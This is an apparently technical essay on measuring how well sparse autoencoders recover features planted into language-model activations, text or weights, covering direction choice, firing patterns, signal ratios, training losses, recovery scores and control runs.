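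How the behaviour was introduced into the model also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b-it. Each had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of the training methods used example conversations, documents that conveyed the quirk indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, they altered part of the data from a stage of OLMo's original training, to approximate a quirk that had arisen naturally.

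A quirk might be easier to detect in one model than in another simply because the first model shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates, mostly within six percentage points of the rate for the model trained by the seventh method. They then tried to detect the quirks with four interpretability methods. In most cases, a quirk was substantially easier to detect in some models than in others. The ranking of training methods varied with the quirk, the model and the detection method, but the more natural seventh method often produced models that were harder to interpret. The quirks were generally much harder still to detect in another set of models that had learned them from a different model's responses.

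A method that finds a fine-tuned feature may therefore have had an unusually easy target. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs, but found "little valid signal" and left them out of the main results. This could mean that the SAEs missed the quirks, or that the models didn't represent the quirks as sparse directions. Nobody can tell which without a known direction, and that is a serious drawback for evaluating SAEs.

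### Planting a marker in the text

The experimenter can alter the input text and leave the model unchanged. For example, they could insert the word "bicycle" into a random half of a set of film reviews, run the model on all of them, and train an SAE on the activations. They know which reviews contain the word and where, and the model represents it however it normally would.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues used this idea in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). The method they studied looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values, in the hope that this direction represents truth. When they added either "banana" or "shed" to the end of each film review, the method often learned to separate the banana reviews from the shed reviews instead of the positive from the negative. This showed convincingly that the method could learn an irrelevant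 property. They didn't need to know which direction actually represented the added word, because they could judge the method by its classifications.

Testing an SAE's decoder directions requires a reference direction for the planted feature, usually estimated as the average activation with the marker minus the average without it. In the running example, suppose the marker shifts activations by 5 in a constant direction, and the host activations average roughly zero. With n independent activations in each group, the random error in the estimate has a length of about 28√(2/n). For n = 100, this is 4.0, and the estimate's expected cosine with the true direction is about 0.78, rising to 0.97 for n = 1,000. Running the same reviews with and without the marker would usually reduce the error further.

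More data won't help if the marker has no single direction. "Bicycle" may change the activation one way at the word itself and another way at the end of the review, so the estimate depends on which tokens the experimenter averages. For the same reason, there is no obvious list of tokens on which the feature should fire. A classifier trained to locate information about the marker may find a direction that plays no part in the model's computation, because even suitable random networks make every pairwise combination of their input features readable, according to a proof cited in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

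Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested existing SAEs by inserting text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. They then added a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent to non-reasoning text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each latent by its strongest response. Even so, many latents that looked like reasoning features evidently responded to words such as "wait".

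They also offer a theoretical reason why an SAE might prefer the word. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue direction plus a random part spread over n other directions, with a total expected squared length of b². An L1 penalty with coefficient λ removes any component smaller than λ/2. The more directions the random part is spread over, the smaller its components are and the more of them disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of its squared length that survives is at most

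√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b

If λ is half of b, the limit is 48% for n = 16 and 5% for n = 64. The proof assumes that the dictionary contains all the right directions, so a real SAE could do worse.

A planted marker may well have one effect that is the same everywhere and another that depends on the surrounding sentence. An SAE could capture the constant effect and miss the varying one. The experimenter might not notice, because the averaging used to estimate the marker's direction also removes most of the varying effect. A high cosine between the decoder direction and the estimated direction would then overstate how much of the marker's effect the SAE had found.

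A marker has one advantage over an arbitrary vector. It means something in ordinary language, so the experimenter knows what a correct description would be. Chanin couldn't use synthetic features to check automated interpretability because there was no text to describe. The marker should be something the model is unlikely to represent already, such as a rare combination of words. If it were a common word like "bicycle", the SAE might find the model's existing feature for that word instead.

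### Which procedure to use

For the running example, stored activations are the best place to start. Measuring a detection limit requires many features with known strengths and firing rates, and only this method supplies them with little effort. The other methods are useful for questions that can't be answered with stored activations, and the experimenter could apply them to a few features after finding out what the SAE can detect.

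| Question | Where to plant | What the experimenter knows exactly | What they must estimate or assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strong and how frequent must a feature be for an SAE to recover it from this model's activations? | Stored activations | Direction, firing pattern and strength | That natural features also appear as added vectors | One pass through the model |
| Do later layers preserve or use a vector, and can an SAE trained there find it? | Running model | Everything at the insertion point, and the total change on each token afterwards | A single direction for the later layers, if there is one | A new pass for every setting |
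| Can an SAE find something that the model has learned to do? | Weights | The behaviour the experimenter trained for, and the vectors if they used a simple adapter | The direction actually written, and whether the training method gives a typical result | Training and checking each feature |
| Does an SAE pick up a known property of the text, and can automated interpretability describe it? | Text | Which passages contain the marker, and where | Direction, strength and the tokens on which the feature should fire | A pass over the altered text, plus enough examples to estimate the direction |

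## Choosing the directions, how often they fire and how strongly

An experimenter working with stored activations can give a planted feature any direction, firing pattern and strength. These choices interact, because a strength that is easy to detect in one direction can be undetectable in another.

### Strength relative to the background

Whether a feature is easy to detect depends on how its strength compares with the ordinary variation of the host activations in the same direction. If C is the covariance matrix of the host activations, their variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. The *signal ratio* is the feature's strength divided by the standard deviation of the background along v:

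a / √(vᵀCv)

In the running example, the mean squared length of the host activations is 28² + 5² = 809. If the data are centred (their average is zero), this is also their total variance. If that variance were spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 1.03 in every direction, and a feature of strength 5 would have a signal ratio of about 4.9.

The variance of real activations may be spread much less evenly across directions. Their principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variance lies along each. Suppose the top component holds half the variance, as could happen if a few entries take enormous values (known as massive activations). The standard deviation along that component is then about 20, so a feature of strength 5 planted along it has a ratio of strength to standard deviation of 0.25. At right angles to the component, the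 standard deviation is 0.73 and the ratio is 6.9.

When the feature is rare, a ratio of 4.9 allows good detection only if the SAE learns a high threshold. Suppose the background is even and normally distributed, the feature fires on one token in 1,000, and a latent fires whenever the activation along v exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 2.5, halfway between 0 and 5, the latent detects over 99% of the feature's firings. But the background alone crosses the threshold on 0.7% of tokens, so only 12% of the latent's firings are correct. Raising the threshold to 4 increases precision to 95% and reduces recall to 84%.

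An encoder can sometimes do better by measuring in a different direction. For a normally distributed background, the best linear detector measures along C⁻¹v and has a ratio of

a√(vᵀC⁻¹v)

which is never lower than the signal ratio. Take a direction halfway between the dominant component and a direction at right angles to it. The signal ratio for strength 5 is only 0.35, but an encoder that ignores the dominant component gets 4.9. A low signal ratio therefore doesn't make a feature undetectable. It does make the feature hard to detect for an SAE that has to measure along its own decoder directions, like those of Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, which use the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. The experimenter should record both ratios.

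One should subtract the mean before computing C, and not infer the variance from the activations' lengths, because the lengths include any constant offset. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports an average cosine of about 0.42 between pairs of real activations, measured from the SAE's decoder offset. The average would be close to zero if the activations were centred on that point. If the activations in the running example were equally off-centre, about 40% of the 809 would be a constant offset and not variance, and the signal ratio for an even background would be about 6.3 instead of 4.9.

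Nobody knows how strong natural features are. In SynthSAEBench, features have average strengths between 4 and 5. This fits the other settings, since 34 perpendicular features of strength 4.8 add up to a vector of length 28. But if 100 equally strong features, also perpendicular, made up a vector of that length, each would have a strength of 2.8. A range of about 1 to 10 would cover both cases.

Strength can also vary with the host activation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the added vector's length was a fixed fraction of each activation's length. With a fraction of 5/28, the strength in the running example would be 4.1 for an activation of length 23 and 5.9 for one of length 33. Scaling the strength this way is reasonable if natural features grow with the activation's length, but a detection limit is easier to interpret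 when each feature has a single strength.

### Four ways to choose a direction

The table shows how the choice of direction affects a feature of strength 5 when one component holds half the variance. The ratios for random and covariance-matched directions are medians.

| Direction | Signal ratio along v | Ratio for the best linear encoder | Risk of collision with a natural feature |
|---|---|---|---|
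| Random | 5.7 | 6.9 | Very low |
| Matched to the covariance | 0.44 | 5.7 | Overlaps with many, but probably matches none |
| Outside the top component | 6.9 | 6.9 | Very low |
| Borrowed from another SAE | Depends on the latent | Depends on the latent | High if the SAE comes from the same model and layer |

To draw a random direction, the experimenter generates 768 independent numbers from a normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its length. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with directions drawn this way, then adjust them to reduce the overlaps. Among 1,000 random directions, the cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour is typically about 0.12, so the planted features barely interfere with each other. Few random directions point along the dominant component, and in the example only about one in 25 has a signal ratio below 3.

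A planted direction is also very unlikely to nearly match that of a natural feature. If a model had a million natural features in random directions, the closest to a given planted direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.18 with it. Even that much overlap could cause interference, because a natural feature of strength 20 at that angle adds 3.6 along the planted direction.

The main weakness of random directions is that features planted along them may be too easy to recover. A strong, frequent natural feature creates variance along its own direction, so natural features may lie disproportionately in directions where the background varies a lot. Random directions mostly lie elsewhere.

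One can make **covariance-matched directions** by drawing them from a normal distribution with covariance C, or by subtracting one real activation from another and rescaling the difference to length one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added both kinds of vector to GPT-2's activations. The two kinds changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount, and both changed them more than random directions did. They point out that, under the linear representation hypothesis, the difference between two activations is a combination of natural features, some with negative signs. Such a direction is a realistic mixture of features, but there is no reason to think it resembles an individual feature.

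In the example, the typical covariance-matched direction has a cosine of 0.56 with the dominant component, so two typical ones have a cosine of about 0.31 or −0.31 with each other. This makes them harder to tell apart than random directions, but an encoder that cancels the dominant component can still detect them. Covariance-matched directions are therefore a good test of whether an SAE has learned to cancel the background.

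**Directions outside the top principal components.** The experimenter draws a random direction, subtracts its projection onto the top components, and rescales what remains. This is close to a best case for the SAE. If it misses a strong feature there, large background variation along v can't be the explanation. But removing too many components leaves directions in which the host hardly varies, where even a very weak feature would be trivial to detect. Success there is little evidence that the SAE can find natural features.

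**Borrowed decoder directions.** Of the four kinds of direction, decoder directions from an SAE trained on a real model are the most like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether language models treat such directions differently. They changed early activations along two directions, separately and in various mixtures, and measured the change in a late layer. They then fitted an exponent to the results. After adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, the exponent is 2 if the mixtures have as much effect as the pure directions, and above 2 if the pure directions have more.

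In Gemma-2-9B, the mean exponent was 2.28 for the decoder directions of 33 highly active latents and 2.42 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". It was 2.03 for random directions, 2.03 for principal components and 2.05 for averaged differences between unrelated activations. Matching the covariance of real activations is evidently not enough to raise a direction's exponent much. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that an exponent above 2 seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. Random directions also had different effects in the introspection study, where three models gave the correct position of an injected random vector at most 7% of the time, far less often than for vectors that represented concepts.

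These results matter mainly if later layers will process the planted vector. With stored activations, borrowing directions mainly adds a risk of collision. Suppose a planted feature fires on 0.1% of tokens and shares its direction v with a natural feature that fires independently on 1%. A latent that detects both perfectly will fire on every token with the planted feature, but only 9% of the tokens it fires on will have that feature. Its decoder direction will match v exactly, but it would do so even if the experimenter had planted nothing.

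The experimenter can train an SAE on the unaltered host activations and discard any planned direction that one of its latents already matches. Alternatively, the experimenter can apply one random rotation to all the borrowed directions. This moves them away from the natural features and preserves the angles between them, but it also destroys their relationship to the background covariance.

For the running example, random directions are the best main set because they rarely collide and their signal ratios vary little. A second, covariance-matched set would show how much the detection limit depends on the choice of directions.

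### Firing patterns

The simplest method is to make the planted feature fire independently on each token with probability p, regardless of the text and the other features. Nothing in the host activation then predicts the planted feature, so a latent that fires on the right tokens must have detected the planted vector itself. Natural features are unlikely to fire this way.

The method in SynthSAEBench can make planted features fire together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw one normally distributed number per feature, with the desired correlations between the numbers. A feature fires when its number exceeds a threshold, which is 3.09 for a firing rate of 0.001. They also use a hierarchy in which a child feature can fire only when its parent does, which lowers the child's firing rate. A child that would otherwise fire on 1% of tokens fires on only 0.1% if its parent fires on 10% of them, so they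 raise the initial rates to compensate.

Whether a planted feature fires can also depend on the text. Suppose 1% of tokens have some property, such as being inside a quotation. If the feature fires on 9% of those tokens and 0.01% of the others, its overall firing rate is about 0.1%, and 90% of its firings are on tokens with the property.

Making the planted feature fire on exactly the tokens that have the property would be a mistake, because the model may already have a natural feature for quotations, with direction w, and the two would then always fire together. If both have strength 5 and are at right angles, two latents would have values adding up to 10, while a single latent pointing halfway between v and w would have a value of only 7.1 and therefore a lower L1 penalty. That latent's cosine with v is 0.71, which the experimenter would probably count as a failure, even though nothing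 in the data distinguishes the two features.

A looser link doesn't fully solve the problem. If the planted feature fires on half of the quotation tokens and nowhere else, the L1 penalty is still lower with one latent for the combination and another for w alone. Choosing where the feature fires by coin flip avoids this problem, so it probably gives an optimistic detection limit. A sensible design would measure the limit with coin flips first, then repeat some features with the same directions, strengths and firing rates, but make their firing depend on the text. Any change in recovery would then be due to the firing pattern.

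### When learning a planted feature pays

A planted feature that fires with probability p and strength a increases the total variance by p(1 − p)a². With p = 0.001 and a = 5, the increase is 0.025, or about 0.003% of the total variance of 809 in the running example. Explained variance would therefore look the same whether or not the SAE had learned the feature, but learning it might still reduce the training loss.

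#### With an L1 penalty

Suppose the host has no component along v and no other latent responds to the planted feature. If the SAE ignores the feature, the error on each firing is a². If it has a latent with decoder direction v and value f, the loss on each firing is

(a − f)² + λf

This is smallest when f = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. Subtracting this from a² and multiplying by the firing rate gives the expected saving per token:

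p(a − λ/2)², for a above λ/2

If a feature's strength is below λ/2, the best value of f is zero, and learning the feature does not reduce the SAE's loss. Just above λ/2, the reduction is small. With λ = 4, learning a feature of strength 5 reduces the loss by 9 per firing, and learning one of strength 2.5 reduces it by 0.25, so halving the strength makes the reduction 36 times smaller.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from the 2023–24 winter cohort of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, contains the same shrinkage calculation. It also notes that some training code divides the squared error by the number of dimensions d, which raises the minimum strength from λ/2 to λd/2. For the post's own SAEs, trained on 512-dimensional activations from Pythia-70m with λ = 0.002, the minimum was about 0.51. Without the division, it would have been 0.001. A detection limit is therefore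 hard to interpret unless the experimenter reports how the code computes the loss.

The formula doesn't apply to every SAE. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) avoided the shrinkage by determining which latents are active separately from estimating their values. If the penalty is instead a fixed λ for each active latent, the saving is p(a² − λ) and the minimum strength is √λ.

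#### When latents are scarce

According to the L1 formula, any isolated feature stronger than λ/2 is worth learning, however rare it is. Firing rate starts to matter when features compete for a limited number of latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated SAE training as a problem of allocating latents to features. They ignored shrinkage. If the features are perpendicular single directions, each with strength 1, giving a latent to feature i reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is how often the feature fires. The best SAE therefore learns features in decreasing order of frequency.

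With unequal strengths, the order depends on p(a − λ/2)² instead. If the least valuable latent in the dictionary saves s per token, a planted feature has to save more than s to deserve a latent. The predicted detection limit is therefore

a = λ/2 + √(s/p)

For example, suppose λ = 4 and the limit is 5 at a firing rate of 0.001. The formula then predicts a limit of 2.9 at a rate of 0.01 and 11.5 at a rate of 0.0001. A hybrid test could check whether the real limit matches these predictions.

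The value of s depends on the host activations, and it could be high if some natural features aren't single directions. Michaud and colleagues considered features whose values lie on a curve or surface, such as a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its loss on a circle by adding latents that each cover a smaller arc, even if this uses up latents that could have represented rarer features. In one of their simulations, where the most frequent feature behaved this way and the others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when they trained SAEs on toy features whose values also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping. They don't know which case is closer to a real language model.

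#### With TopK

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it allows only K active latents per token. When a planted feature fires, its latent removes a² of error but displaces another latent that would have removed m². The expected saving is therefore p times the average of a² − m² over the feature's firings, with negative values counted as zero. If the displaced latent would always have removed 4, a feature of strength 5 saves 21 per firing, and one weaker than 2 saves nothing. The experimenter can estimate m² in advance by training a TopK SAE on the unaltered host and measuring how much error the weakest active latent removes on each token.

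#### Where the approximations fail

All these calculations ignore the background along v. The background makes a latent's input noisy, and other latents may already reconstruct part of the planted vector. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* also warns of *regression dilution*, in which a noisy input makes the learned values too small. The effect should be worse for rare features, because interference causes a larger share of their latents' firings.

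The measurements in that post contradict part of the simple theory. After the initial training, the decoder was trained further without the sparsity penalty, which should have increased the average value of every latent by about the same amount. Instead, the increase had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of the firing frequency. This is hard to explain because the true strengths and firing rates of the features in Pythia-70m are unknown. One could repeat the measurement with planted features, whose strengths and firing rates are known.

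Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic experiment with 128 features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50. This is evidence against the TopK calculation, which suggests that increasing K should make features easier to learn because the displaced latents would be less valuable. One possible reason for the result is that an SAE allowed more active latents than it needs can reconstruct the data from blends of features. A hybrid test should therefore try several values of K.

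The formulas also compare finished dictionaries, but training may never reach the best one. With the batch size of 1,024 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, a feature with a firing rate of 0.001 fires about once per batch. A feature with a rate of 0.00001 fires about once in 100 batches, so a latent may get too little signal to start learning it.

Chen and colleagues' method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different target firing frequencies. It lowers a latent's offset if the latent fires too often and raises it if the latent hardly fires. In the synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, the method recovered every feature when the targets covered the features' frequencies, but only 3.9% when the targets were misspecified. Planted firing rates should therefore extend beyond the range the SAE was designed for.

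### How many features to plant

Each planted feature adds variance, takes up places among the active latents, and needs a latent of its own. If too many features are planted, the SAE's performance will depend more on them than on the host. In the table, every feature has strength 5 and the SAE has 4,096 latents.

| Planted features | Firing rate | Added variance, relative to the host's | Planted features active per token | Share of latents needed |
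|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.3% | 0.1 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3% | 1 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 31% | 10 | 24% |

The last row clearly involves too much planting. If K were 32, planted features would need nearly a third of the 32 places on an average token. Even in the second row, where the added variance is modest, a quarter of the dictionary would have to represent planted features.

The detection-limit design can avoid this by spreading its 1,000 planted features over several SAEs. Suppose the ten strengths are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the five firing rates are 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. Planting 20 features for each combination in a single dataset would add 4.2% to the variance. Splitting them across five datasets, with four features per combination in each, reduces the increase to 0.8% per dataset. Each dataset then has 200 planted features, about 0.18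 of which are active per token, and representing them takes 5% of the SAE's latents. No threshold for acceptable distortion has been established, but the experimenter can halve the number of planted features in one dataset and see whether the detection limit changes.

### Planting before or after normalisation

Many training pipelines rescale activations before the SAE receives them. If the code multiplies every activation by the same constant, planting features before or after rescaling gives the same signal ratio, provided that the experimenter also multiplies the recorded strengths by that constant. The L1 coefficient λ needs adjusting too, because halving the activations without changing λ doubles the minimum strength that the SAE can learn, measured in the original units.

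Chen and colleagues divide each activation by its own length to make training more stable. Planting features after this step keeps each feature's strength constant, which makes a detection limit simpler to measure. Planting them before it is more realistic, because natural features go through the same step, but the division then makes a planted feature's strength vary with the length of its host activation. Setting the strength to a fixed fraction of that length would largely remove this variation.

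Whitening, a more drastic transformation, rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction. The signal ratio then equals the ratio for the best linear encoder. For the direction halfway between the dominant component and a perpendicular one, the ratio would rise from 0.35 to 4.9. An SAE trained on whitened data might therefore detect features it would otherwise miss.

But whitening also changes angles, so an SAE can appear to have learned a direction that it got wrong. In the same example, the whitened planted vector points almost entirely along the perpendicular direction. A latent that missed the dominant component would still have a cosine of 0.999 with the whitened vector, but only 0.71 with v after conversion back to the original coordinates. The experimenter should plant the features before whitening and convert the decoder directions back before comparing them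 with the record.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) provides experimental evidence that rescaling affects recovery. It studies the scaling that occurs when a network's final layer turns its activations into output scores. Xiao and Wilson generated synthetic data by adding two of 16 random directions in eight dimensions, then stretched some dimensions more than others. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is called the condition number. They trained TopK SAEs, converted the decoder directions back to the original coordinates, and measured recovery as the average cosine between matched directions.

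| Condition number | Recovery from stretched data | Recovery with the stretching removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| 10 | 0.744 | 0.913 |
| 30 | 0.633 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 0.506 | 0.913 |

The stretched and unstretched data contain the same information, since either can be converted into the other. Stretching matters partly because it changes how much each error adds to the loss. If one dimension is stretched by 100 and another by 1, errors that were equal before stretching count 10,000 times as much in the first. In a separate experiment with a condition number of 100, Xiao and Wilson raised recovery from 0.484 to 0.628 by correcting the loss for this, and to 0.818 by also removing the stretching from the encoder's input.

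Removing the stretching did not always improve recovery. When Xiao and Wilson generated the features directly in the stretched coordinates, SAEs trained in those coordinates had a recovery of 0.836, compared with 0.482 for SAEs trained on data with the stretching removed. The experiment was small and fully synthetic, and the advantage of training in the coordinates where the features were generated may be smaller in a hybrid test, where planted features are only a small part of the data.

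Planted features drawn only in raw or only in whitened coordinates are a poor basis for choosing between raw and whitened training. For example, random directions drawn in raw coordinates might favour raw training simply because they were drawn there. A fairer comparison would draw half of the directions in each coordinate system and report recovery separately for each half.

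## Training the dictionary and scoring what it recovers

Once the planted data are ready, the experimenter can train a new SAE on them or run them through an existing one. Using an existing SAE takes almost no compute, but it tests something different.

### A new SAE or a frozen one

The test measures whether a new SAE learns a latent for the planted feature. A frozen SAE can't learn one because its decoder directions are fixed. Among 16,384 random decoder directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a random planted direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it, so that latent alone can account for only about 2% of the planted vector's squared length. A frozen SAE will therefore almost always fail to represent the feature, whether or not training would have found it.

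An SAE's latent values can also be misleading. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) computed a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) by averaging the differences between Gemma 2 2B's activations on 340 pairs of contrasting prompts. When they ran this vector through a published SAE for the same layer, the strongest latent had a value of 95.04. The same latent had a value of 89.06 on a vector of zeros, and four of the five strongest latents were the same for both vectors.

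The cause is a large component that all ordinary activations share. The encoder's offsets cancel this component (the offset is 86.20 for the strongest latent), but the subtraction that produces a steering vector removes it, so the offsets have nothing to cancel. Lengthening the vector to match ordinary activations doesn't restore the component. Latent values also can't be negative, although a steering vector may reduce some features. Of the latents that were active on the prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the desired behaviour. In one case, a reduction in one latent appeared as an increase in another because their directions had a cosine of −0.82.

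Anyone using a frozen SAE in a hybrid test should therefore give it the whole mixture, h + av, and never v alone. They should also run it on h and subtract the two sets of latent values, so that decreases show up as well as increases. Mayne and colleagues suggest a similar subtraction for contrasting prompts, but warn that it introduces the SAE's error twice. The difference shows how an unfamiliar feature disturbs the existing latents. Planting one of the frozen SAE's own decoder directions and checking whether its latent fires tests the encoder separately from the dictionary. Neither procedure shows what an SAE can learn, so measuring a detection limit requires training new SAEs.

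### Four scores

Let vⱼ be a planted direction and dᵢ the decoder direction of latent i, both of length one. The simplest score is the **best cosine**:

cⱼ = the largest value of vⱼ · dᵢ over all latents i

Korznikov and colleagues measured recovery this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ignored the sign of the cosine, but a hybrid test should keep it. A latent's value is never negative, so a latent that points along −v can't add v to the reconstruction.

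Published studies require a cosine of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 for a match. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept it as a match for either. The running example uses 0.8. Reporting the full distribution of cosines is also worthwhile. In the synthetic experiment by Lamsiyah and colleagues, for example, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at K = 20 and 24.2% at K = 30, with a threshold of 0.9. These percentages don't show whether the other features fell just below the threshold or were lost altogether.

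Best cosine can count the same latent twice. In the running example with a dominant component, two typical covariance-matched directions can have a cosine of 0.31, and a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.81 with both. **One-to-one matching** prevents this by assigning a different latent i(j) to each of the J planted features. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest average:

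mean matched cosine = (1/J) Σⱼ vⱼ · dᵢ₍ⱼ₎

The two methods should rarely disagree on random planted directions, which are nearly perpendicular. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on whole dictionaries and found that the sets of matched latents were almost identical.

The third score measures **firing** on tokens held out from training:

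F1ⱼ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tokens on which the planted feature and its matched latent both fire. FP counts the tokens on which only the latent fires, and FN counts those on which only the feature fires. The experimenter should choose the latent by its direction before computing F1, because the best F1 among thousands of latents could be high by chance. Scoring rare features also requires a lot of held-out data. A feature with a firing rate of 0.00003 fires about 30 times in a million tokens, so a measured recall of 50% would have a standard error of nine percentage points. Ten million tokens would reduce the error to three points.

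Even a good detector can have a low F1 if the background obscures the feature. With an even, normally distributed background and a firing rate of 0.001, the best threshold along v gives an F1 of about 0.89 for strength 5 but only 0.69 for strength 4. If the test required an F1 of 0.8, features of strength 4 would fail however well the SAE had learned them. The running example therefore requires an F1 of 0.5. It also records the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the true labels, which helps distinguish features the SAE failed to learn from features that are hard for any linear method to detect.

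That classifier's performance isn't an absolute upper limit. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simple model with overlapping features and normally distributed noise, no function of a single projection can generally give the exact probability that a feature is present. Most SAE encoders compute each latent from a single projection. TopK is an exception because whether one latent fires depends on the values of the others.

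The last score is the **error in strength**, also measured on held-out tokens. If decoder directions have length one, it is

eⱼ = (average value of latent i(j) when feature j fires) − aⱼ

The experimenter can also fit a straight line to the measured strengths of all recovered features, plotted against their true strengths. With an L1 penalty of λ = 4, the simple theory predicts a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2, because every latent loses λ/2. A slope below 1 would mean that the SAE loses a proportion of the strength instead of a fixed amount. Astronomers made a similar check on the software for Kepler, a space telescope that looked for planets. They added artificial planet signals to its data and compared the measured signal-to-noise ratio with the expected one. According to *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I* (2013), the fitted line was

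measured = 0.9973 × expected − 0.0151

so the software preserved individual signals almost perfectly.

### When two latents share a feature

An SAE may represent one planted feature with two latents, and the scores then conflict. Suppose a feature of strength 5 fires on 1,000 held-out tokens. In a *split by occasion*, both latents point along v, but one fires on 600 of those tokens and the other on the remaining 400. In a *split by direction*, both latents fire on all 1,000 tokens and point 40 degrees to either side of v, so their contributions sum to exactly the planted feature. Assume that neither latent fires on any other token, and that the matching picks the more frequent latent when both are equally aligned with v.

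| How the SAE represents the feature | Best and one-to-one cosine | F1 | Error in strength | Result at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Recovered |
| Split by occasion | 1.00 | 0.75 | −2.0 | Recovered |
| Split by direction | 0.77 | 1.00 | −1.7 | Missed |

The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases. If the SAE has spare latents, the training loss doesn't penalize a split by occasion, because each token still needs only one latent with a value of 5. A split by direction, however, raises the sum of the latent values to 6.5, which increases an L1 penalty, and it takes up two of the K places in a TopK SAE.

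Keeping the F1 threshold and recording the split is better than raising the threshold to 0.8, which would exclude the split by occasion but also weak features that one latent represents as well as possible. The experimenter can group all latents whose cosine with v is at least 0.8 and compute the group's F1, counting the group as active when any member fires. This gives 1.00 for the split by occasion. To detect a split by direction, the experimenter can reconstruct the same token with and without the planted feature and subtract the second reconstruction from the first. If the difference is close to av, the SAE represents the feature, even though no single latent does.

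Features that share a few dimensions may be especially prone to this. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Within the plane, they learned directions that varied between runs and matched the true features less well, although the plane itself was partly reproducible. SAEs could similarly fail to recover individual planted directions that crowd into a few dimensions.

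### Latents that match no planted feature

With 4,096 latents and 200 planted features, at least 3,896 latents will be left over. If the experimenter counted these as false positives, even a perfect SAE would have a precision of only 4.9%. Many of the leftover latents should represent natural features, so the precision of the whole dictionary is undefined.

This means the test can't penalise an SAE for learning meaningless latents. Doubling the dictionary size might recover a few more planted features but also add thousands of latents that correspond to nothing, and the scores would reflect only the recovered features. Comparisons between SAE types should therefore use the same number of latents and, as far as possible, the same average number of active latents.

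### Controls and chance levels

A **paired run** uses the same host activations, starting weights and data order as the main run, but no planted features. The experimenter scores the resulting SAE against the directions planted in the main run. If a latent already matches one of these directions, recovering that direction in the main run is not evidence that the SAE learned the planted feature. Comparing the two dictionaries also shows which natural latents disappeared, since every recovered feature occupies at least one latent and can displace a natural one.

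**Sham directions** come from the same distribution as the planted ones and have their own recorded firing patterns, but the experimenter never adds them to the activations. The experimenter then scores them in the same way, using the same SAE. If none of 200 shams passes, the 95% upper limit on the false recovery rate is about 1.5%, assuming they are independent. Shams are particularly useful when firing depends on the text. In the earlier example, 90% of a feature's firings were inside quotations, which made up 1% of tokens. A natural latent that detected quotations perfectly would have an F1 of 0.16 with that feature, even if it had never been added.

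A rough chance level for the cosine comes from treating the decoder as m random directions in d dimensions. The cosine of each with v is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, or 0.036 in the running example. To leading order, the largest absolute value among m of these is

√(2 ln(2m) / d)

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.165, which is a slight overestimate. The next correction lowers the typical value to about 0.150. If the score keeps the sign of the cosine, m replaces 2m and the leading-order value is 0.159. By any of these estimates, random directions would practically never reach 0.8.

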